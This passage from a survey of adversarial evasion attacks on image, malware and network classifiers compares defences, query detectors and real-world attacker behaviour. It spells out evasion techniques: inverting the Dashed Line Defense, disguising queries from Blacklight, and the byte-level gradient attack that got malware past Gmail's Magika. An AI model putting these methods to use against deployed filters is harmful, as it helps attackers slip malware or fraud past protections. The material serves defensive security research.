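| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Noise on logits | Scaling, up to 10 | Scaling, up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 97.0% | 78.4% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 53.2% | 82.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 64.5% | 76.5% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
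| Square Attack | 100% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| Loss of accuracy (points) | – | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the wider range, 99% of the draws exceed 10, which turns a lead of 1 logit into a probability above 99.99%. The classifier therefore outputs near-certain probabilities almost every time, which nearly hides the scores. The Square Attack's remaining successes took only 14 queries on average, so it seems to succeed early or not at all.

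The defence makes the scores less reliable for honest users. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy) rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one.

Averaging helps an attacker less here than against noise. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, averaging over ten queries per trial raised the Square Attack's success rate from 40% to 55% with the narrower range, and from 36% to 43% with the wider one.

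An attacker may do better than averaging by using the ratio of logit differences described earlier for Auto-PGD, because the random factor m cancels out of it. An attacker who sees precise scores for at least three classes could compute this ratio from a single query. If the service returns probabilities, large values of m make this harder because most of the probabilities round to zero. In the threat model of *Random Logit Scaling*, however, the attacker can see the scaled logits.

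### The Dashed Line Defense

A defender can also alter the scores using a fixed rule. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, divides the possible margins into intervals. In its simplest version, the displayed margin rises within each interval as the true margin falls, so the attacker's progress looks like a setback. An attacker who knows this can look for higher displayed margins instead.

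A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches along a sine curve. An attacker can respond by reversing direction whenever progress stalls. On CIFAR-10, *Random Logit Scaling* reports that reversing after ten failures raised the Square Attack's success rate against this version from 45.8% to 81.4%, but also raised average queries from 115 to 2,946.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, designed a rule to mislead the attacker in both directions. At their settings, it divides the margins into intervals of length 6, and each interval into 50 thin slices. The defence uses two formulas in alternate slices. For a true margin L between 0 and 6, they are:

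- High: displayed margin = 1.8 + 0.7L
- Low: displayed margin = 1.8 − 0.3L

These are raw scores, so the margin can exceed 1. As the true margin falls from 4.1 to 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8, the attacker sees 4.67, 0.60, 4.53 and 0.66. An attacker who reaches 4.0 keeps that image because its margin appears to be only 0.60. Every smaller margin in the interval appears as more than 0.60, so the attacker rejects any further progress unless it produces a wrong label. An attacker who looks for higher values gets stuck in the same way at 3.9, which appears as 4.53.

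Fu and colleagues tested the defence on three ImageNet networks with the Square Attack at ε = 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries per image. Besides the standard attack, they tried three adaptive tactics: reversing direction when progress stalls, accepting some changes that look worse, and accepting them less often as the attack goes on. The table shows WideResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 images that it originally classified correctly.

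| Defence | Standard Square Attack | Most successful of the four tactics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise (stronger setting) | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, simplest version | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine version | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The best tactic therefore beat the Dashed Line Defense on 39% of images. On the other two networks, it succeeded on 34% and 19%.

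None of these tactics uses the two formulas directly, but an attacker who knows the settings could. The high formula gives only values above 1.8 and the low one only values below it, so the attacker can tell which was applied and undo it. A displayed margin of 4.53 converts back to (4.53 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 3.9, and 0.60 converts back to (1.8 − 0.60) / 0.3 = 4.0. The defence therefore depends on keeping its settings secret, and an attacker might be able to work them out from jumps in the displayed margin.

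The Dashed Line Defense doesn't change labels, but it can badly distort confidence. In a two-class problem, displaying a true lead of 4.0 as 0.60 lowers the reported confidence from 98% to 65%. Longer intervals protect better but distort the scores more.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues choose the altered scores separately for each input. Their defence computes the true gradient of the margin exactly, then searches for scores whose apparent gradient points as far from it as possible, while keeping the same top class and limiting the total change in the probabilities. For ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores directly.

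The table gives success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at ε = 0.05, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Random Logit Scaling | AAA, sine version | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| Bandits | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |

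Gradient confusion does not outperform other defences on every network. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it reduced the Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, while AAA reduced it to 26.7%.

Gradient confusion doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes classification take about 15% longer. It also distorts the scores more than the other defences in the comparison. On ImageNet, it moved an average of about 29% of the total probability between classes, compared with about 16% for Random Logit Scaling and 5% for input noise.

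It is not clear why the defence works so well. During Square Attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent gradient was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. For very small random steps, an angle of 27 degrees makes about 15% of the attacker's comparisons wrong. The Square Attack takes larger steps, so its share of wrong comparisons may be higher.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. Averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images and reversing direction succeeded on 30.1%, both below the ordinary Square Attack's 33.8%. Averaging cannot help against a defence that contains no randomness, and the reversing tactic came from work on AAA, so these results are weak evidence about how an attack designed for gradient confusion would perform.

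### Ignoring the scores

All three 2026 defences leave the predicted label unchanged, so label-only attacks work as before. The defences also give limited protection against attackers who see scores, because those attackers can ignore the scores and use only the labels. In the test described earlier, DPAttack fooled a ResNet-50 on every image with labels alone, averaging 180 queries.

*Random Logit Scaling* justifies focusing on score-based attacks by noting that label-only attacks need far more queries. That argument is now weak for untargeted attacks, but still reasonable for targeted ones. If users don't need scores, a defender can get at least as much protection by withholding them.

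### Fingerprinting queries

In stateful detection, the defender records past queries and looks for clusters of near-duplicates, which query attacks produce but ordinary users rarely do. It can also work against label-only attackers, because it examines the inputs rather than the classifier's answers.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, proposed a detector that compares short fingerprints instead of whole images. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows:

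1. Round every colour value to a multiple of 50 levels, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Lay the values out in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time.
3. Mix each window's contents with a secret random value and convert the result into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. This gives 3,053 numbers.
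4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint.

Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint. The attacker doesn't know the secret value, so they can't predict which windows determine the fingerprint. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes.

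Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets, and it detected every attack before the attack succeeded. On ImageNet, it raised the first alarm after an average of 48 queries for the Boundary Attack and two to seven for the others. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images caused a false alarm.

Attackers can switch accounts, so Li and colleagues rejected flagged queries instead of banning the sender. No attack then succeeded within 100,000 queries. An earlier detector cleared its record after each alarm and caught less than 2% of attack queries, so attackers with several accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

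An attacker can try to avoid detection by sending only a query or so between the times Blacklight clears its record of past queries, but if the defender clears it daily, HopSkipJump needs about three years to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier. Attacks that need very few queries are a greater threat. In simulated attacks of ten queries, Blacklight detected 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of attacks by a label-only version of NES, though it caught more than 90% of the other three kinds.

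### Evading detection, and a reply

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers could adapt to such detectors, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. In their method, the attacker first probes the detector to find how different two queries must be to avoid a match, then adds enough random variation to an existing attack to keep its queries that far apart.

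In tests of this method against Blacklight on 20 ImageNet images, HopSkipJump succeeded within 50,000 queries on 35% of the images and the Boundary Attack on 55%. Successful HopSkipJump attacks averaged about 23,000 queries, roughly as many as without a defence in the same study. Neither attack succeeded on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can also target the fingerprint directly. Changing one value in every block of 20 by a full rounding step alters almost every window, and a Boundary Attack that added this change evaded Blacklight. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added randomness to DPAttack's queries for the same purpose, and Blacklight detected none of the attacks at its standard ImageNet settings.

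A defender can catch disguised queries by accepting looser matches, but that causes more false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a second check to remove them. The detector first groups similar queries, using coarser and partly random rounding. It then tracks the score of the class predicted for the first image in each group through the later queries. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this score tends to drift. Similar pictures from a security camera should show no such pattern. The detector raises an alarm if a statistical test finds that successive scores are related.

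The experiment mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table shows averages over five attacks, including the Square Attack and HopSkipJump.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries detected | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries detected | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
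| Blacklight, retuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, which is why its rate is much higher here than in its original test. The two-stage detector does much better, but its ImageNet false-alarm rate reached 9% in the Boundary Attack test. At the average rate of 6%, a service that receives a million similar harmless queries a day would wrongly flag 60,000 of them.

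The detector may also be too slow. It needs at least 15 similar queries to run its statistical test, and on average it took 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The Square Attack and DPAttack need medians of 11 and 39 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, which means many attacks would finish before the detector identified them.

Feng and colleagues' method failed on every image against the detector's first stage, although the test covered only 20 images per data set and two underlying attacks. The test did not include an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the scores, for example by reordering the probes within a HopSkipJump round.

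### Counting flagged queries separately

Some classifiers exist to catch forbidden inputs, such as malware or indecent images. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a query costs the attacker much more if such a classifier flags it, because the operator may then suspend the account. They measure the cost of an attack as

(all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

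Here "flagged" means that the classifier recognised the input as forbidden, not that a detector found a near-duplicate. Score-based attacks such as the Square Attack start from a flagged input and stop at the first one that passes, so every query before the last is flagged.

Label-only attacks usually measure the distance to the boundary by binary search, and about half of those queries fall on the flagged side. The attacker can instead start from an image that passes and move it towards the original in small steps. The first flag marks the boundary, so each measurement requires only one flagged query. With 10,000 possible positions, this can take thousands of queries, while binary search takes about 14. As a compromise, the attacker can search in 100 large steps and then in 100 small ones, which takes at most about 200 queries, with at most two flagged.

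The table gives the median number of queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50. A query is flagged if the network returns the original class. The attacks run until the median change reaches 10 under ℓ2 or 8/255 under ℓ∞. "Low-flag" versions use the step-by-step search, and their figures are approximate, calculated from the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
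|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| ℓ2 | Opt | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| ℓ2 | Low-flag Opt | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| ℓ2 | Low-flag HopSkipJump | about 1.1 million | about 610 |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 |
| ℓ∞ | Low-flag RayS | about 390 | about 103 |

The original attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by flagged queries. But once Opt uses the new search, it has fewer queries flagged than HopSkipJump, even though the original Opt needs the most queries of any original attack. Opt spends nearly all its queries measuring distances, and the attacker can make those queries less likely to be flagged. HopSkipJump mostly sends single probes near the boundary, and about half of those get flagged whatever the attacker does. Its low-flag version therefore replaces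 the probes with Opt's distance measurements.

Whether making more queries to get fewer flagged is worthwhile depends on how much more a flagged query costs the attacker than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. On the table's figures, low-flag HopSkipJump costs less than the original only above a ratio of about 3,300, so either version could be the better choice. Low-flag RayS costs less than the original across the whole estimated range.

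They also attacked a commercial detector of indecent images. To reach a median change of 32 brightness levels, which people can see, RayS needed 172 flagged queries and the low-flag version needed 79. If an account can make seven flagged queries without being banned, the attacker needs 25 accounts with RayS and 12 with the low-flag version.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises the low-flag attacks because they can send millions of ordinary queries for every hundred flagged ones. It proposes attacks that the user can adjust according to how much worse a flagged query is than an ordinary one.

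Low-flag attacks would also be poor at evading stateful detection. A step-by-step search sends long runs of nearly identical images, the pattern Blacklight is built to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not design their attacks to avoid such a detector. A defender who both counts flags and compares queries would therefore make the attacker's choice harder than either measure does alone.

### Attackers who don't need the answers

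An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can run the attack on a private copy and get true scores by leaving out the step that alters them. The defender sees none of the queries to this copy, only the one finished image that the attacker submits. Blacklight then has no earlier version to match the image with, and defences that change only the scores do not correct its wrong label.

An attacker with a good surrogate has nearly the same freedom. The best transfer attack described earlier fooled undefended classifiers on more than 90% of images, and it produces no flagged queries before the real attempt. Li and colleagues did not design Blacklight to stop transfer attacks, and they suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself.

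Monitoring can still make it harder to build a surrogate from the target's answers. To train one for a malware or content filter, the attacker must submit examples of forbidden inputs, and the filter will flag many of them. An attacker who can download a suitable public model doesn't need to submit these examples.

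## What access do attackers have in practice, and which family do they use?

Attackers seldom have the parameters of the classifier they want to fool, and often they can't see its outputs either. In the main field study of their methods, phishers had tried to confuse a commercial detector by cropping, blurring or removing company logos, which requires no gradients. But white-box attacks can also work outside the laboratory. In 2025, researchers used one to send malware through Gmail, which was possible because Google had published the parameters of a model in Gmail's malware filter.

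### From published parameters to no visible answer

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) divide machine learning systems into open, closed and invisible ones. Anyone can read the code of an open system. People can use a closed system but not inspect it. An invisible system runs in the background, so ordinary users may not learn whether it reacted to them, or why. The table divides these kinds further by what an outsider can do.

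| Situation | Access | Attacks available |
|---|---|---|
| Published parameters | White-box | All three families |
| Model inside a phone app | White-box if the attacker can extract the model, otherwise private queries | All three families, or gradient-free and transfer attacks |
| Cloud service that returns scores | Scores | Gradient-free and transfer attacks |
| Service that returns a verdict | Labels only | Label-only and transfer attacks |
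| System with no visible answer | None | Transfer attacks and guesswork |

Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that 41% of mobile apps using machine learning did not protect their models at all. An attacker who copies a model out of such an app can run FGSM or PGD on it. Even if the model is encrypted, the attacker may be able to query it on their own phone, where the developer cannot count or compare the queries.

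An attacker may learn little from a system they can't see inside, such as Facebook's spam defence. Its first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or compromised accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Classifiers that examine the content of a post come last. The first layer blocks rapid, repeated queries, and a spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The same post can also get different responses at different times. This inconsistency is a serious problem for a label-only attack, because one misleading response can send a binary search into the wrong half of the interval.

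Answers can also be slow. To test a page against the commercial phishing detector in the field study, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. If each test took an hour, 1,000 tests in sequence would take about six weeks.

### The price of 1,000 and 20,000 queries

Queries to an ordinary cloud service are cheap. Amazon's image-labelling service costs $0.001 per image for the first million images a month, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*. AWS sets a default limit of 50 requests a second in two of its US regions and 5 a second in two others. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, the first 1,000 labelling requests each month are free, and requests after that cost $1.50 per 1,000. Google Cloud allows 1,800 requests a minute.

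| Service | 1,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 50 requests a second | $1, 20 seconds | $20, 7 minutes |
| Amazon, 5 requests a second | $1, 3 minutes | $20, 67 minutes |
| Google | Free, 33 seconds | $28.50, 11 minutes |

These times assume that the attacker sends queries at the maximum rate. The attacker can do this for the probes within a HopSkipJump round, but each query in the Square Attack depends on the previous answer. If every answer takes half a second, 20,000 queries for one image take nearly three hours, although the attacker can work on many images at once.

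At Amazon's price, the 11,550 queries in the median targeted NES attack described earlier would cost about $12. The 20 queries that DPAttack averaged on commercial services would cost two cents. AWS also offers new customers up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 queries. Price is therefore a weak defence against most recent attacks on services like these.

The attacker's own time can matter much more. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered the code of ten phishing pages without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors returned a phishing probability for each page, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

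The winning team had two members and finished on day 42, while the third-place contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners therefore worked up to 84 person-days, compared with up to 12 for the other contestant, and used 288 fewer queries, which would cost about 29 cents at Amazon's price. They had reason to use fewer because the contest broke ties by number of queries. The winners had first planned to copy the detectors with surrogate models, but dropped the plan because it would have taken too many queries. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages instead.

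### Decision trees have no slope to follow

Fraud detectors and other classifiers of tabular data often use ensembles of decision trees. Each tree compares input values with fixed thresholds and returns a number, and the classifier adds up the numbers. Suppose a detector flags a payment if the total from these two trees is above zero:

- Tree 1 returns +2 if the payment is over $500, and −1 otherwise.
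- Tree 2 returns +0.5 if the account is less than 30 days old, and −2 otherwise.

A payment of $700 from a 12-day-old account scores 2.5. At $699 the score is still 2.5, so the gradient is zero, as it was for the classifier that rounds its input, and gradient attacks fail. But at $500 the score drops to −0.5 and the payment passes, so random search can still find an amount that works.

An attacker who has the trees can search more systematically. The score changes only when a feature's value crosses a threshold, so the attacker needs to test only one value from each interval between thresholds. Two features with one threshold each give four combinations, but ten features with ten thresholds each give 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion.

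An exact solver can attack a tree ensemble without testing every combination of threshold outcomes one by one. The attacker describes the ensemble with 0-or-1 variables that record which side of each threshold the input is on, and adds rules that make every tree return the number for that combination. The solver then either finds the smallest change to the input that brings the trees' total to zero or below, or proves that no such change exists within the budget, though it may take too long to finish on a large ensemble. This is a white-box attack that uses no gradient, so it belongs to none of the three families.

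Trees do not stop gradient attacks altogether, since an attacker can still use a surrogate that has gradients.

### Inputs that have to stay valid

Any combination of colour values is a valid image, but most combinations of numbers do not describe possible network traffic. Suppose an intrusion detector describes a connection by its number of packets, total size and average packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average of 500 bytes. A gradient step might change these values to 11 packets, 4,900 bytes and an average of 510. No real connection can have these values, because 4,900 divided by 11 is about 445.

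The attacker also has to keep the traffic useful, so they may be able to add padding or delay a packet, but not remove data that the attack needs. Vassilev and colleagues describe two methods that follow such rules. FENCE, which was tested on malicious domains and network traffic, runs a white-box gradient attack that respects known relations between features. The other method, by Sheatsley's group, learns the rules from data and adjusts each adversarial example to satisfy them. Both groups found that attacks designed for continuous inputs such as images produced impossible examples.

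An attacker may be unable to build anything with a given set of features, even if the features are consistent with each other. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains in a case study of Windows malware that a gradient attack on features is useful only if the attacker can then make a real file with the resulting features.

*NetGuise* (2026) tests an attack on traffic classifiers that censors might use. The attack disguises traffic without querying the censor's classifier, while the censor retrains on disguised traffic from earlier rounds. The attack's lead in success rate over competing methods widened from about 21% to about 30% over these rounds. This suggests that it adapts better than the competing methods, but does not show how often any of them would succeed against a real censor.

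### Thirteen bytes in a malware file

In the Gmail attack, a gradient method worked within such constraints. Scanning every attachment with every malware detector would be slow, so Gmail uses a neural network, Magika, to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type, Gmail may send it to a scanner poorly suited to PDFs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that Gmail was using the same Magika parameters that Google had published.

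Their attack adapts a method designed for language models:

1. Find bytes that can change without damaging the file, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for those bytes, and select the positions where it is largest.
3. Try other values at these positions, one change at a time, and run each altered file through a private copy of the model.
4. Keep the change that gives the lowest loss, and repeat.

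As in targeted FGSM, the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it, so the loss must be computed with a wrong file type as the correct answer. The third operation is needed because bytes are whole numbers. A gradient may favour raising a byte from 65 to 65.3, but the smallest possible increase is to 66, which may have quite a different effect.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. When Nasr and colleagues ignored the rules of file formats, changing five bytes fooled it 90% of the time. When they kept the files valid, in seven common formats, they needed to change 13. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

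These rates are for Magika alone. To test the whole system, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular virus scanners did not recognise, altered it to fool Magika and a simpler file-type checker, and removed the ".pdf" extension. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. The attack can therefore work end to end, but this was a single demonstration, and a recipient might be less likely to open a file with no extension.

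Keeping the parameters secret would have given only limited protection. Nasr and colleagues trained a surrogate on similar data, with the same design as the target but different random starting weights. With ten bytes changed, 35% of the adversarial examples made on the surrogate fooled the target. Adding more surrogates brought the rate close to that of the white-box attack.

Adversarial training on changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time.

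The team's own defence scrambles the input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before passing it to the model. The model is trained on scrambled files, and Google keeps the key secret. An attacker who trained 512 surrogate models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has put this defence into Gmail.

A malware author can use more than 50 bytes, however, because nobody checks whether a file's bytes look natural. Nasr and colleagues estimate that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the beginning. They acknowledge that an attacker who has the key or can send enough queries could still get past the defence.

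### What phishers were doing

To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a security company for records from its phishing detector, a group of image classifiers that check web pages for copied logos, login forms and other signs of phishing.

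In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages related to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers searched these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. The detector was uncertain about most of the other pages because they differed from its training data, for example by showing a company's new logo.

The 100 pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once. The phisher had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages and cropped the image on 20, and the logo was blurry on 23. Other pages left out the name or logo, stretched the logo or put a pattern behind it. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

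Vassilev and colleagues conclude from this study that the attackers did not use optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious, because a screenshot cannot prove how someone made a page. The researchers also looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed any attack that made it confident a page was harmless. Gradient attacks can make a classifier confident in a wrong answer, as FGSM did with handwritten digits. The study is therefore strong evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that optimised attacks are absent.

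Other real cases involve simple methods too. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Prosecutors say a man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

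Researchers have carried out more technical attacks on commercial products. One group evaded Cylance's malware detector, and another trained a surrogate model to get past Proofpoint's email protection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues against treating such demonstrations as real-world attacks, because it's often unclear who would want to carry them out.

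Papers from 2025 and 2026 do little to change this conclusion. Nasr and colleagues write that very few real attackers have used gradients to harm a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports no concrete evidence of a gradient attack on a network intrusion detector outside research. But it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, as does *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), so neither paper adds independent evidence for the claim.

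### Is white-box testing realistic?

Critics of white-box testing argue that it exaggerates the danger because attackers choose the easiest method that works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a version of this argument in an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. In his view, building a tool that produces many different attacks with no shared pattern for defenders to recognise is harder than computing an adversarial example. He asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

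Research has also concentrated on conditions that many attackers never face. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 89% of the papers tested only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. In a 2023 talk, they added that only three of the papers reported a cost in money and none counted human effort.

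For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense* argues that most defences against gradient attacks have drawbacks that outweigh the little protection they bring. Outsiders cannot see the detector's gradients or query it, so the paper treats blind changes to traffic, which need no knowledge of the model, as a more practical threat.

Supporters of worst-case testing can cite Magika, a component of Gmail's malware filter. Gmail's users could not inspect the filter, but publishing Magika gave every attacker white-box access to that component. Parameters can also leak, and attacks built on a surrogate model may work nearly as well. A defender who tested only blurred logos and random edits would learn little about these risks.

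Attack methods also spread from one kind of target to another. Nasr and colleagues adapted a method built to find text that manipulates language models, and they needed only modest changes to use it on files. The tests on published defences showed that AI agents can now write and run some of these attacks themselves. That may reduce the engineering work that Berlin describes, but it is not evidence that criminals are using gradient-based attacks.

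The two sides disagree partly because field studies estimate which attacks are common now, while white-box tests estimate how much damage a capable attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues accept that gradient attacks are rare, but they used one to find the weakness in Gmail. They then chose a defence that makes attacks harder for outsiders, even though it would fail against someone with full access.

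Defenders should prioritise tests according to what outsiders can obtain. If anyone can download the model or extract it from an app, defenders should expect white-box access and test for it first. If outsiders can neither copy nor query an intrusion detector, testing simple changes to the traffic is more urgent, and a white-box attack shows what could happen if the model leaked.
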